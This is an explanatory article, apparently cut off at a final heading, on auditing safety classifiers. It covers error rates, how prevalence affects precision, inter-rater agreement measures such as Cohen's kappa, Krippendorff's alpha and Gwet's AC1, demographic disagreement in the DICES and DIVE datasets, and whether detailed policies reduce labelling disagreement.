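# Auditing the reliability and bias of labels from learned content safety classifiers for text, images and combined inputs

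## What does a safety classifier output, and how can its labels go wrong?

A safety classifier is a trained model that labels or scores a piece of content, such as a post, a photograph or a question typed to a chatbot, under a written policy. The policy defines what counts as unsafe, usually in categories such as hate, self-harm or sexual content. It can be long. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted about 3,000 words in the policy of the social network Bluesky and about 26,000 in Meta's. Social media platforms use classifiers to find posts that break their rules, and AI developers use them to screen what people send to a language model and what the model sends back. An audit checks whether people should act on the resulting labels and scores.

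### From a policy to an action

OpenAI's *Moderation*, the documentation for its free moderation service for developers, uses a frame from a war film as an example. The model returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories. The frame gets 0.86 for violence, 0.38 for graphic violence and close to zero for everything else. A threshold, the score above which content counts as unsafe, turns each score into a yes or a no. In this example, violence is a yes and graphic violence is a no, and the service flags the frame. The developer then decides whether to block it, let it through or send it to a human reviewer. OpenAI advises treating the scores as signals for that decision rather than as the decision itself.

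The advice matters because acting on a correct label can still be a mistake. OpenAI defines its violence category as content that depicts death, violence or physical injury, so the war film belongs in it, but a film review site would have no reason to take the picture down. Thresholds can also become outdated. OpenAI keeps upgrading the model behind the service and warns that rules built on the scores may need recalibration, so a site that removes everything above 0.8 could see its removals change without changing any settings itself.

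Many systems run several classifiers in a row. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes small, fast filters that pass only content relevant to the main risks to a slower model. The filters have to catch nearly all unsafe content, because the slower model never receives what they miss. If the filters pass on 95% of the unsafe items and the slower model catches 90% of those, the system catches 85.5%, and no improvement to the slower model can raise the total above 95%. An audit of the slower model alone would not detect the unsafe items that the filters missed.

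OpenAI released a classifier for images of child sexual abuse in November 2026. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that OpenAI gives access only to organizations that have human review of flagged content and a way to report it.

### Three kinds of classifier

The model behind OpenAI's moderation service, omni-moderation-latest, is a trained filter with fixed categories, several of which, including hate, cover only text. OpenAI still offered it in the second half of 2026. A developer who wants different categories has to find or train another filter. Such filters are fast and hard to outperform on their own task. According to OpenAI's own guide, a classifier trained on thousands of examples will probably do better on a given task than the company's newer model, which takes a written policy as input.

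A guard model is a general language model, or a vision-language model that also takes images, that has been trained further to judge safety. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, as the company's latest guard model. It writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, after "unsafe", the categories that the content violates. It gives no score unless the operator calculates one from the probabilities of the words, as Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024) did in *Granite Guardian* to attach a confidence figure to the yes or no of IBM's guard models. Some guard models use more than two labels. Qwen (2025) released Qwen3Guard with graded risk levels, one of which is "controversial", and anyone who needs a binary label must decide whether to count that level as safe or unsafe. That choice changes the measured error rates even though the model stays the same.

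The newest designs read a policy that the operator supplies at run time. Mistral AI's *Shieldstral 1.0* (2026) dates the public preview of one such model, Shieldstral, to August 4, 2026. The operator writes a question, for instance whether a text promotes violence, and attaches the text or image. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, give the step from there to a score. The model produces a raw number for the word "yes", z_yes, and another for the word "no", z_no, and the score is

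s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)).

With the threshold at 0.5, the label is whichever word has the larger raw number. The score is 0.73 if "yes" leads by one unit and 0.88 if it leads by two. The formula doesn't guarantee that 73% of the items scoring 0.73 are unsafe, so someone has to check that against data. A high score also means "yes" to whatever the operator asked. About 30% of the question phrasings that Calvi and colleagues generated for images were inverted. For example, some asked whether a picture is safe from violence, so a high score meant that it was. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) audited ShieldGemma, an earlier Google model that uses the same 0.5 threshold.

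OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, takes a whole policy document instead of a question and writes out its reasoning before the label. It handles only text. OpenAI's guide reports reasonable output with policies of around 10,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but gives 400 to 600 as the best length. It also reports that accuracy fell slightly as more policies were added to one prompt. A platform with thousands of words of rules therefore has to shorten or split them. If the shortened version is poor, the model can apply it correctly and still give posts labels that are wrong under the full policy.

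The distinction between guards and policy readers is becoming less clear. Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, which NVIDIA released in June 2026, applies a fixed list of categories by default and a custom policy on request (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, 2026). CoPE-B-S1, a newer policy reader released on October 22, 2026, handles many policy questions in a single pass, according to Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026).

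### Counting the errors

To score a classifier, an auditor needs a reference label for every item. People usually supply these labels, which may be wrong. *KidsNanny* (Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues, 2026) tested several classifiers on 1,054 images from the sexual-content category of UnsafeBench, a public test set. Readers can recover the counts for LlavaGuard, a vision-language guard, from the published percentages.

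| | Labelled unsafe | Labelled safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe by the reference label | 567 | 116 | 683 |
| Safe by the reference label | 91 | 280 | 371 |
| Total | 658 | 396 | 1,054 |

The false positive rate is the share of safe items that the classifier labelled unsafe (91 of 371, or 24.5%). The false negative rate is the share of unsafe items that it labelled safe (116 of 683, or 17.0%). Recall is the share of unsafe items that it labelled unsafe (567 of 683, or 83.0%). Precision is the share of flagged items that are unsafe (567 of 658, or 86.2%). Raising the threshold reduces the number of safe items flagged but increases the number of unsafe items missed.

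Panchal and colleagues built one of the competing products in this test, so their ranking deserves some caution. Their arithmetic is also worth checking. For ShieldGemma 2, Google's image classifier, they report 93.56% recall, 64.96% precision and 64.80% accuracy (the share of all labels that match the reference). The set contains 683 unsafe images out of 1,054, so the reported recall and precision imply an accuracy of about 63%. The reported 64.80% happens to equal the share of unsafe images, which is the accuracy of a filter that flags everything.

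Precision differs from the other rates in one respect that causes a lot of confusion. False positive and false negative rates each look at one row of the table, but precision mixes the rows, so it depends on prevalence, the share of all items that is unsafe. If p is the prevalence, R the recall and F the false positive rate, then

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F).

Here are LlavaGuard's two error rates applied to 10,000 items, once with half of them unsafe and once with one in a hundred.

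| | 50% prevalence | 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe items | 5,000 | 100 |
| Unsafe items flagged | 4,151 | 83 |
| Safe items | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| Safe items flagged | 1,226 | 2,428 |
| Precision | 77.2% | 3.3% |

Precision is lower in the right-hand column only because far more of the items are safe, and the classifier wrongly flags a quarter of safe items. For half of its flags to be right at 1% prevalence, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.8%. Other guard models also lose precision when unsafe items are rare. Hugging Face lists 69% recall and an 11% false positive rate for Llama Guard 4 on English text, which gives 86% precision at 50% prevalence and 6% at 1%.

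That calculation holds the error rates fixed, but in practice they also vary with the content being classified. Panchal and colleagues ran their classifiers on 11,685 photographs without people, and every model wrongly flagged only about 1% of them, whereas LlavaGuard wrongly flagged 24.5% of the safe images in UnsafeBench. With a 1% false positive rate and the same recall, precision at 1% prevalence would be around 46%. A false positive rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which safe items were tested. Singh and colleagues measured an average false positive rate of 3.0% for Nemotron on three sets of harmless images. Scanned documents and forms were the main source of errors, perhaps because they look like private records.

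Real posts show both effects at once. Majumdar and colleagues labelled 1,000 random Bluesky posts by hand and found 2.7% unsafe; among 1,000 posts that Bluesky's own moderation had already labelled, 83.7% were. They gave Bluesky's policy to Gemma 4, a general-purpose model from Google, and its precision was 0.42 on the random posts and 0.87 on the moderated ones. It would be easy to put the whole difference down to prevalence, but recall changed as well, from 0.67 to 0.97. Working back from the published figures, the false positive rate went from under 3% to roughly three quarters. Had the error rates stayed where they were on random posts, precision on the moderated set would have reached about 99%. The safe posts in that set are ones Bluesky's system had flagged and the annotators then cleared, so they sit close to the line, and Gemma 4 tended to flag them too. (The recall figure for random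 posts rests on only some 27 unsafe posts, so it is a rough one.)

### Reliability, validity and bias

An auditor needs to know more than how many errors a classifier makes. Reliability is whether the same content gets the same label again, on a second run or after a change that should not matter. An auditor can test it without knowing the correct labels, by running the classifier twice and comparing the results. Validity is whether the label matches the policy, and testing it requires reference labels. Bias, as used here, is whether errors fall more heavily on some groups of people than on others. To test for bias, an auditor needs to know which group each item concerns, and also needs either reference labels or counterfactual pairs, meaning two items that differ only in the group named and should get the same label.

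A model can label content with perfect consistency and still be useless. Before Calvi and colleagues trained Shieldstral, they tested the small general model they were building on, and it answered "no" to every question about whether an item was a violation. Its recall was therefore zero. Its accuracy was 37.8% only because "no" was correct for that share of the test items, which were harmful in a different way from the one the question asked about. This model would get a perfect score on any test of consistency. It would also pass a comparison of miss rates between groups, because it misses every violation in every group.

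Working models can show milder versions of this. When Majumdar and colleagues varied how much of Bluesky's policy they put in the prompt, 95 to 96% of a model's labels stayed the same. Yet on random posts Gemma 4 reached an F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall that runs from 0 to 1, of only 0.52. High stability is also easier to reach when nearly all posts are safe, because two sets of labels will mostly agree whatever happens to the few flagged posts. A change in 4% of labels can then be enough to halve the number of flags. Agreement coefficients, which subtract the agreement expected by chance, are designed to correct for this.

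A label's validity depends on the policy it is judged against. Majumdar and colleagues used Bluesky's rules to evaluate Llama Guard 4 on 1,000 posts from verified organizations, such as news outlets and universities. Annotators judged none of the posts unsafe, but the model flagged 15.3% of them when it used its own categories, which Meta had trained it to apply to conversations with AI models. With Bluesky's policy in the prompt, it flagged 4.5%, while the general model from which Meta made Llama Guard flagged 2.0%. Most of the excess flags therefore came from applying the wrong policy, but Llama Guard 4 still flagged more posts than the general model when both used Bluesky's.

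Error rates can differ sharply between groups, as they do for OpenAI's classifier for child abuse images. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) draws on the performance figures that OpenAI published with the classifier. The main detection signal caught 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5 to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the test. A single overall figure could hide this gap. If one abuse image in ten were tagged Black and the classifier caught 88% of the rest, total recall would still be about 85%. Whether the gap is as wide in real traffic depends on how closely the test images resemble that traffic. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that the makers of rival classifiers publish no such figures, so nobody can say whether those classifiers do better.

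## How is agreement between labellers measured?

The people who supply reference labels often disagree about what is unsafe. If two trained reviewers give different labels to a third of the posts in a test set, a classifier that disagrees with one of them is not necessarily wrong. Auditors therefore measure agreement between labellers before they count errors. They can use the same calculations to compare two classifiers, or a classifier with a person.

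### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment*, Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to resist harmful requests and used Llama Guard to count how often it still gave an unsafe answer. They had a second judge built on a DeepSeek model label the same 400 answers to check whether the result depended on the judge.

| | DeepSeek: unsafe | DeepSeek: safe | Total |
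|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard: unsafe | 36 | 26 | 62 |
| Llama Guard: safe | 13 | 325 | 338 |
| Total | 49 | 351 | 400 |

Raw agreement, P_o, is the share of items that get the same label from both. Here it is (36 + 325) / 400, or 0.90. That sounds reassuring, but both judges label most answers safe, so they would often agree even if each handed out its labels at random. Llama Guard labels 84.5% of the answers safe and DeepSeek 87.75%. Random labels in those proportions would both be "safe" for 0.845 × 0.8775 = 0.741 of the answers and both "unsafe" for 0.155 × 0.1225 = 0.019. Chance agreement, P_e, is the sum of the two, 0.76. In general,

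P_e = Σ_k p_k q_k,

where p_k and q_k are the shares of items to which the first and the second labeller give label k.

Cohen's kappa is the improvement over chance as a fraction of the largest improvement possible:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e) = (0.9025 − 0.7605) / (1 − 0.7605) = 0.59.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

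A simpler measure is agreement on one label at a time. Agreement specific to the unsafe label is twice the number of items that both judges labelled unsafe, divided by the total number of unsafe labels they gave: 2 × 36 / (62 + 49) = 0.65. The same calculation gives 0.94 for the safe label. An unsafe label picked at random therefore has only about a two in three chance of matching the other judge's label.

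Another comparison in the same paper suggests that this pattern is not limited to the 400 answers. Shen and colleagues took 252 requests for which Llama Guard had labelled the original model's answer unsafe and the retrained model's answer safe. DeepSeek labelled 246 of the retrained model's answers safe, but it agreed with both labels for only 146 requests. It must therefore have labelled at least 100 of the original model's answers safe, or about 40%. The share is similar in the table above, where Llama Guard labelled 62 answers unsafe and DeepSeek labelled 26 of those (42%) safe. Raw agreement still reached 90% because the retrained model gave so few unsafe answers.

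### More labellers, missing labels and degrees of severity

Cohen's kappa takes exactly two labellers. Fleiss' kappa takes any fixed number r of labels per item, and different people may label different items. If r_ik labellers give item i the label k, observed agreement is the share of pairs of labellers who agree, averaged over the N items:

P_o = (1/N) Σ_i Σ_k r_ik(r_ik − 1) / (r(r − 1)).

Suppose three of five people label a post unsafe and two label it safe. Of the ten pairs of labels, four agree, so the post contributes 0.4. Chance agreement is Σ_k π_k², where π_k is the share of all labels, pooled together, that are k. The last step is the same as for Cohen's kappa.

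Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e.

D_o is the average difference between two labels of the same item, and D_e is the average difference between two labels drawn at random from the whole data set. Written out, with m_i labels on item i and n labels in total on items that have at least two,

D_o = (1/n) Σ_i [1/(m_i − 1)] Σ_(a≠b) d(x_ia, x_ib),

D_e = [1/(n(n − 1))] Σ d(x, y),

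where x_ia is the a-th label on item i, and the last sum runs over all ordered pairs of labels in the data. For plain categories, the difference d is 0 if two labels match and 1 if they don't. For the two judges above, D_o is 0.0975 and D_e is 0.239, so alpha is 0.59. Fleiss' kappa is also 0.59.

Alpha can handle severity levels through the choice of d. On a scale from 0 to 4, squaring the difference makes a disagreement between 0 and 4 count sixteen times as much as one between 0 and 1. This assumes that the steps of the scale are equal in size. Where that is doubtful, a rank-based version of alpha is available. For two labellers, weighted kappa also handles severity levels. It is κ_w = 1 − Σ w_ij o_ij / Σ w_ij e_ij, where o_ij is the share of items that the first labeller rated i and the second rated j, e_ij is the share expected by chance, and w_ij is the penalty for that mismatch.

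The table below draws on two guides from medical research: *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) and *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* (Zapf, Castell and colleagues, 2016).

| Labels to compare | Suitable coefficient |
|---|---|
| Two labellers, plain categories | Cohen's kappa |
| Two labellers, ordered severity levels | Weighted kappa |
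| Three or more labellers, no labels missing | Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha |
| Some labels missing | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Three or more labellers, ordered severity levels | Krippendorff's alpha with graded differences |

Missing labels can greatly distort some measures of agreement. Zapf and colleagues simulated labelling studies with three to ten raters and found practically no difference between Fleiss' kappa and alpha when the data were complete. They then deleted labels completely at random in three of their scenarios. With half the labels gone, alpha stayed within 1% of its true value on average, but Fleiss' kappa, which requires the analyst to drop every incomplete item, was 24 to 26% too low. But labellers who are allowed to skip upsetting images will probably skip the worst ones, and alpha does not correct for labels that are missing for such reasons.

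### Is it a flaw that kappa depends on prevalence?

Compare the two judges with an invented pair who disagree on exactly as many items but find about half of the content unsafe.

| | Llama Guard and DeepSeek | Balanced example |
|---|---|---|
| Both unsafe | 36 | 180 |
| Only the first unsafe | 26 | 26 |
| Only the second unsafe | 13 | 13 |
| Both safe | 325 | 181 |
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
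| Chance agreement | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.59 | 0.81 |

Kappa is much higher in the balanced example, although raw agreement is identical. Some statisticians regard this as a defect. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* calls it a paradox and recommends a different coefficient, Gwet's AC1, when one of the outcomes has a prevalence above 60%. That would cover nearly every safety data set drawn from real traffic. AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement, which for two labels is

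P_e = 2π(1 − π),

where π is the share of all labels that are "unsafe". This estimate can't exceed 0.5. For the two judges it is 0.24, where kappa's is 0.76, and AC1 comes out at 0.87. Gwet's objection to kappa, which *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* outlines, is that it works out chance agreement from all the labels. Labellers presumably guess on only a few hard items, so kappa may subtract far too much.

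The argument for kappa rests on the meaning of reliability, which Geijer and colleagues define partly by how well measurements distinguish one case from another. If nearly everything is safe, high raw agreement is weak evidence that labellers can pick out the few unsafe items. If two people each flag 10 of 400 posts and never flag the same one, their raw agreement and AC1 are both 0.95, while kappa is −0.03. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* presents a similar table as an example of the paradox. For a safety audit, kappa is surely the more useful figure here, since the two people have not agreed on a single unsafe post.

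But kappa can also change when the labellers' accuracy stays the same. Suppose two reviewers each catch 90% of unsafe posts and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones, with independent errors. Their kappa would differ between a set that is half unsafe and one that is 2.7% unsafe, the share that Majumdar and colleagues found among random Bluesky posts.

| | 50% unsafe | 2.7% unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.86 | 0.90 |
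| Kappa | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Agreement specific to the unsafe label | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| AC1 | 0.73 | 0.89 |

The reviewers are equally careful in both columns, so kappa is misleading as a grade for the reviewers. But the labels are worse in the right-hand column. Out of 1,000 random posts, each reviewer flags about 24 unsafe posts and 49 safe ones, and the two reviewers' mistaken flags mostly fall on different posts. Kappa reflects this, but AC1 doesn't. The dispute is therefore partly about what the coefficient is for. Kappa describes how far a set of labels can be trusted on the content at hand, which is usually what an auditor needs, but it is a poor way to compare reviewers who worked on different content. Publishing the full table of counts lets readers calculate whichever figure they prefer.

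### Cut-offs for "good" agreement

Researchers often describe kappa values in words. On the best-known scale, by Landis and Koch, anything above 0.6 is at least "substantial", so the 0.59 for Llama Guard and DeepSeek is "moderate". *Inter-Rater Reliability of Collateral Status Assessment Based on CT Angiography* gives a different scale, by Fleiss, in which values below 0.4 are poor, values from 0.4 to 0.75 are fair to good, and higher values are excellent.

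These boundaries are not based on any calculation of the harm from wrong labels, and the description a set of ratings receives also depends on the coefficient used. In *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1*, the same psychiatric ratings scored 0.565 ("moderate") by kappa and 0.757 ("substantial") by AC1. Geijer and colleagues consider the Landis and Koch scale inappropriate for AC1, and add that the same level of agreement can be sufficient in one setting and insufficient in another. Zapf and colleagues advise caution with general cut-offs because the coefficients depend so strongly on prevalence.

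Sampling error also makes it harder to assign a kappa to one category. The usual large-sample formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.48 to 0.71 for the two judges' kappa, which covers both "moderate" and "substantial" agreement. For Fleiss' kappa, Zapf and colleagues found that formula-based intervals missed the true value too often. They recommend the bootstrap, in which the analyst draws items from the data set at random with replacement and recalculates the coefficient. The analyst repeats this about a thousand times and takes the range of the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

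### DICES: 104 people rate the same conversations

Most labelling projects use three to five people per item, too few to show how opinion is distributed. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) used far more in *DICES Dataset*. They drew two samples from 8,000 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a Google chatbot into an unsafe reply. In the larger sample, each of the 990 conversations received 60 to 70 ratings from people in the United States and India. In the smaller sample, 123 Americans rated all 350 conversations. They then dropped 19 of these raters for poor work, such as suspiciously fast answers or the same label throughout, which left 104.

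Each rater answered 16 safety questions about a conversation, covering matters such as harmful content, unfair bias and misinformation. A single "yes" made the rater's overall verdict "unsafe". Just over 60% of the verdicts were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) reports alphas of around 0.2 for these verdicts. Treating a single "yes" as unsafe may explain some of the disagreement. If a rater has a 2% chance of wrongly answering "yes" to each question, and these errors are independent, the rater will judge 28% of harmless conversations unsafe.

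An alpha of 0.2 means that one person's verdict is a weak guide to another's. It doesn't mean that the average of many verdicts is worthless. Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, reanalysed the 350 conversations with 112 raters. They split the raters at random into two halves, and the halves' average ratings correlated at 0.95. A typical single rater correlated with the overall average at only 0.51, and the average of three random raters at 0.72. A standard formula from test theory, Spearman–Brown, connects the two levels. If single ratings have reliability ρ, the average of k ratings has reliability

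kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

With ρ at 0.2, that gives 0.56 for five raters and 0.93 for 56, close to the correlation that Movva and colleagues measured. Reaching 0.8 would take 16 raters per item. (The formula treats alpha as a correlation between single ratings, which is approximately right for yes-or-no labels.)

A stable average can still conflict with the policy. Aroyo and colleagues also had trust and safety experts label the 350 conversations, and the experts disagreed with the crowd majority on 34% of them. The experts chose unsafe and the crowd chose safe on 30% of the conversations, while the reverse happened on only 4%.

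### The group association index

Disagreement may be scattered among individuals, or it may follow group lines. Prabhakaran and colleagues devised the group association index to tell these apart:

GAI = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else.

The index divides alpha among group members by cross-replication reliability, a similar measure that compares only pairs of one member and one outsider. An index of 1 means that members agree with outsiders as much as with each other. An index above 1 means that the group has a shared view of its own. Below 1, members agree with outsiders more than with each other, which suggests that the grouping combines people with different views.

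Chance alone will push the index away from 1, particularly in small groups. To test whether chance could explain a result, Prabhakaran and colleagues shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters many times and recalculated the index after each shuffle. They treated the original index as significant if few of the shuffled values were as extreme.

| DICES raters | Agreement within group | Agreement with others | Index |
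|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.187 | 0.175 | 1.07 |
| Women | 0.160 | 0.175 | 0.92 |
| Latine raters | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 |
| White men | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| White women | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Latine women | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

Gender alone made no significant difference. The results for white men and white women went in opposite directions, so analysing white raters as one group would have hidden both. Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute the white men's cohesion to their choosing "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one. The white men's index was the only one in DICES that remained significant after correction for multiple tests, but it is based on nine people.

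The index is the ratio of a group's internal agreement to its agreement with everyone else, so it can be high even when the group's internal agreement is weak. In a second data set, people from 21 countries rated social media comments for offensiveness. Raters over 50 from China and culturally related countries had an index of 2.2, but their agreement with each other was only 0.14, compared with 0.06 with everyone else.

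### DIVE: images and 30 demographic groups

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to images in *Whose View of Safety?*. Their data set, DIVE, contains 1,000 pairs of a prompt and the picture an image generator made from it: 450 that might show bias, 300 sexually explicit and 250 violent. They recruited raters in the United States and Britain from 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. After quality checks, 637 raters remained, each of whom had rated about 50 pairs. Raters scored how harmful they found each pair, and how harmful they thought others would find it, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (completely). Overall reliability was 0.24.

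| Average score, 0 to 4 | Harmful to you | Harmful to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Black raters | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| South Asian raters | 1.04 | 1.36 |
| East Asian raters | 0.91 | 1.24 |
| Latine raters | 0.90 | 1.32 |
| White raters | 0.77 | 1.15 |

Rastogi and colleagues also calculated how likely a member of one group was to give a higher score than a member of another, where 0.5 means no difference. The figure was 0.55 for women against men and 0.57 for Black against white raters, the widest gap between ethnicities. Both gaps are statistically significant but modest. The figures fell to 0.52 and 0.53 when the question was about harm to others, so part of the difference seems to lie in how the pictures affect people personally. An auditor's estimate of the gap would therefore depend on which of the two questions they asked.

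Black raters had the highest index of any single ethnicity, 1.12, with agreement of 0.26 among themselves and 0.23 with others. (These two figures follow the paper's table; its text swaps them by mistake.) Among Black raters aged 18 to 27, the index was 1.38, but agreement within the group was still only 0.33, so grouping people by ethnicity and age leaves most of the disagreement unexplained.

Rastogi and colleagues simulated the small panels that safety teams use. In each of 100 repetitions, they drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, and averaged each set. They then noted which pairs the group's panel would call unsafe and the other panel safe in at least half of the repetitions. Of the 450 bias pairs, panels of South Asian, Latine or Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 (about 6%) that the other panel passed. Panels of women flagged 9 to 14 pairs in each category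 that panels of men passed.

All these figures describe contested pictures. Rastogi and colleagues took their pairs from Adversarial Nibbler, a public collection of images that participants had submitted as unsafe and five trained raters had then checked. Each pair had six earlier labels, including the submitter's, and Rastogi and colleagues gave priority to pairs on which those labels were split, starting with three against three. All six labels were "unsafe" for 44% of pairs in the source collection but only 5.5% in DIVE, while the share with two to four "unsafe" labels rose from 17% to 53%. The reliability of 0.24 therefore does not describe ordinary content. On everyday pictures, most of them harmless, raw agreement would almost certainly be higher, but alpha could be higher or lower, because it falls when unsafe items are rare.

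## What should count as the correct label?

A coefficient such as kappa measures how much labellers disagree, but it doesn't show which of them is right. An auditor who needs one reference label per item has to decide which labeller is right, and that decision depends on why they disagree.

### Three causes of disagreement

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between labeller mistakes, unclear policy and real differences in values, each of which needs a different remedy.

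| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller mistake | The task is to label a chatbot's reply, but the labeller judges the user's message too | Clearer instructions, training and quality checks |
| Unclear policy | The policy bans offensive language, and a lesson quotes some | A ruling on such cases, written into the policy |
| Difference of value | Two people read the rule and the post in the same way, but only one finds the post harmful | A decision about whose view should count, and how |

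Clarifying a vague rule usually means choosing between values, so the last two causes overlap. Suppose a platform decides that lessons may quote slurs. People who object may have good reasons, but a label that follows their view is now wrong under the policy. An auditor therefore has to state whether the reference label represents what the policy requires or what people find harmful.

More detailed rules don't always bring labels closer to what people mean by a word. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, describe a UCLA study that sorted television programmes by violence. The researchers focused on getting labellers to agree and succeeded, but *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would accept.

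### Inferring a labeller's rules from the labels

Asking labellers for their reasons is expensive, and the reasons they give are often not the real reasons behind their labels. Oesterling and colleagues instead fit an "annotator policy model", a simple model that predicts one labeller's labels from what the content mentions.

The method starts with BeaverTails, a public set of questions and chatbot answers. GPT-4o lists the safety-relevant phrases in it, and merging similar phrases leaves 483 concepts, such as ammunition. Software then marks which concepts occur in each text, about ten on average. A mark shows only that the text mentions the concept, not whether the mention is harmful. The last step fits either a weighted sum of concepts, with no negative weights, or a list of rules of the form "unsafe if A and B are both present". Both versions label a text safe unless the concepts in it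 indicate that it is unsafe. Comparing two labellers then means listing the rules that one has and the other lacks.

Oesterling and colleagues first tried the method on five language models acting as labellers. The fitted models correctly predicted 71 to 83% of the labels on new BeaverTails items and 74 to 80% on a second data set, WildGuardMix. On WildGuardMix, the rule lists flagged only 48 to 62% of the items that the labeller had called unsafe. The rules therefore leave out much of what led the labeller to call an item unsafe.

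The method did better at finding a difference that the researchers had planted. They told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another. The rules found only in the first run were all about drugs, and those found only in the second were all about weapons. In another test, they edited unsafe texts to remove whatever had led the fitted model to predict "unsafe". The labeller's new label usually matched the fitted model's prediction, although some edits only added a disclaimer.

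Oesterling and colleagues then studied human raters, using the 350 DICES conversations to look for rules that individual raters followed but the trust and safety experts did not. Some raters called a conversation unsafe because of what the user wrote, even when the chatbot answered well, which the researchers class as a mistake. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The researchers attribute these objections to unclear policy, since the instructions didn't cover such replies.

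However, the researchers assign the cause of a disagreement themselves. When the same method compared age groups, Millennial raters were more likely than older ones to object to a chatbot that answered a flat-Earth claim kindly and then changed the subject. Oesterling and colleagues present this as a difference in values, although a few pages earlier they attributed disagreement over changing the subject to unclear policy. They acknowledge that the models can identify what labellers disagree about but not why.

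The comparison with the experts was also limited because it could only detect raters who were stricter than the experts, although the experts were usually stricter than the crowd majority when the two disagreed. The 43,050 ratings include those of the 19 people whom Aroyo and colleagues had dropped for poor work, which may explain some of the apparent misunderstandings.

### Can a longer policy remove the disagreement?

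If unclear policy is the main problem, more detailed rules should help. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) tested this for harassment, non-violent crime and hate speech. Berlin and Swanda work for Cisco AI Defense, which supplies content moderation to customers. For each category, they wrote a long specification with required elements, an order of decisions, worked examples and rulings on edge cases. The harassment specification is over 300 lines long. They compared these specifications with five short definitions, four published by other organizations and one of their own.

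GPT-5.4 labelled 392 conversations from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, under each of the six definitions. Four people labelled the same conversations using the long specifications. For hate speech, any two of these sets of labels differed on 3 to 20 conversations per 1,000. For non-violent crime, they differed on 209 to 587, so changing the definition could reverse more than half of the labels. Of all the pairs, the people and the model using the long specification agreed most. A published accuracy for "non-violent crime" therefore means little without the definition used.

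Berlin and Swanda then compared how three of the four people and three language models (GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1) judged whether the user intended harm. The models had read the same specifications as the people.

| Conversations without a unanimous label, per 1,000 | Three people | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

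For non-violent crime, that is about 118 of the 392 conversations for the people and 33 for the models. The gaps in the other two categories are only about two and four conversations, so the result depends on non-violent crime.

Berlin and Swanda examined all 91 cases in which the human majority and the model majority differed. People tended to put a conversation in one category without considering whether it also belonged in another. They also reacted to alarming language, such as a death threat with no identifiable target, without working through the rules. Berlin and Swanda conclude that a person cannot keep documents of this length in mind.

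Much of the gap may come from one clause in the specification, though, which classes piracy as a non-violent crime. Three of the four people did not flag a request for a way to download a copyrighted film for free, and Berlin and Swanda count about 100 similar cases. If whoever flagged these requests was usually among the three people in the comparison, piracy could account for most of the 118 split conversations, and one reminder to the labellers might have closed most of the gap.

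The last experiment used WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Six models labelled about 1,200 conversations per category, and Berlin and Swanda weighted the results to reflect ordinary traffic. With their own paragraph-long definitions, the other models gave different labels from Opus 4.6 on 2 to 66 conversations per 1,000. With the long specifications, the rate fell below 3 per 1,000 for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini. The largest reduction was 57-fold, from 22.9 to 0.4 per 1,000.

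Raw rates like these look good whenever flags are rare, and under the harassment specification labellers should flag only when every required element is unambiguously present. Harassment made up about 9 in 1,000 conversations in the traffic Berlin and Swanda used for the weighting, so even one disagreement per 1,000 is not negligible.

### Models can agree and still be wrong

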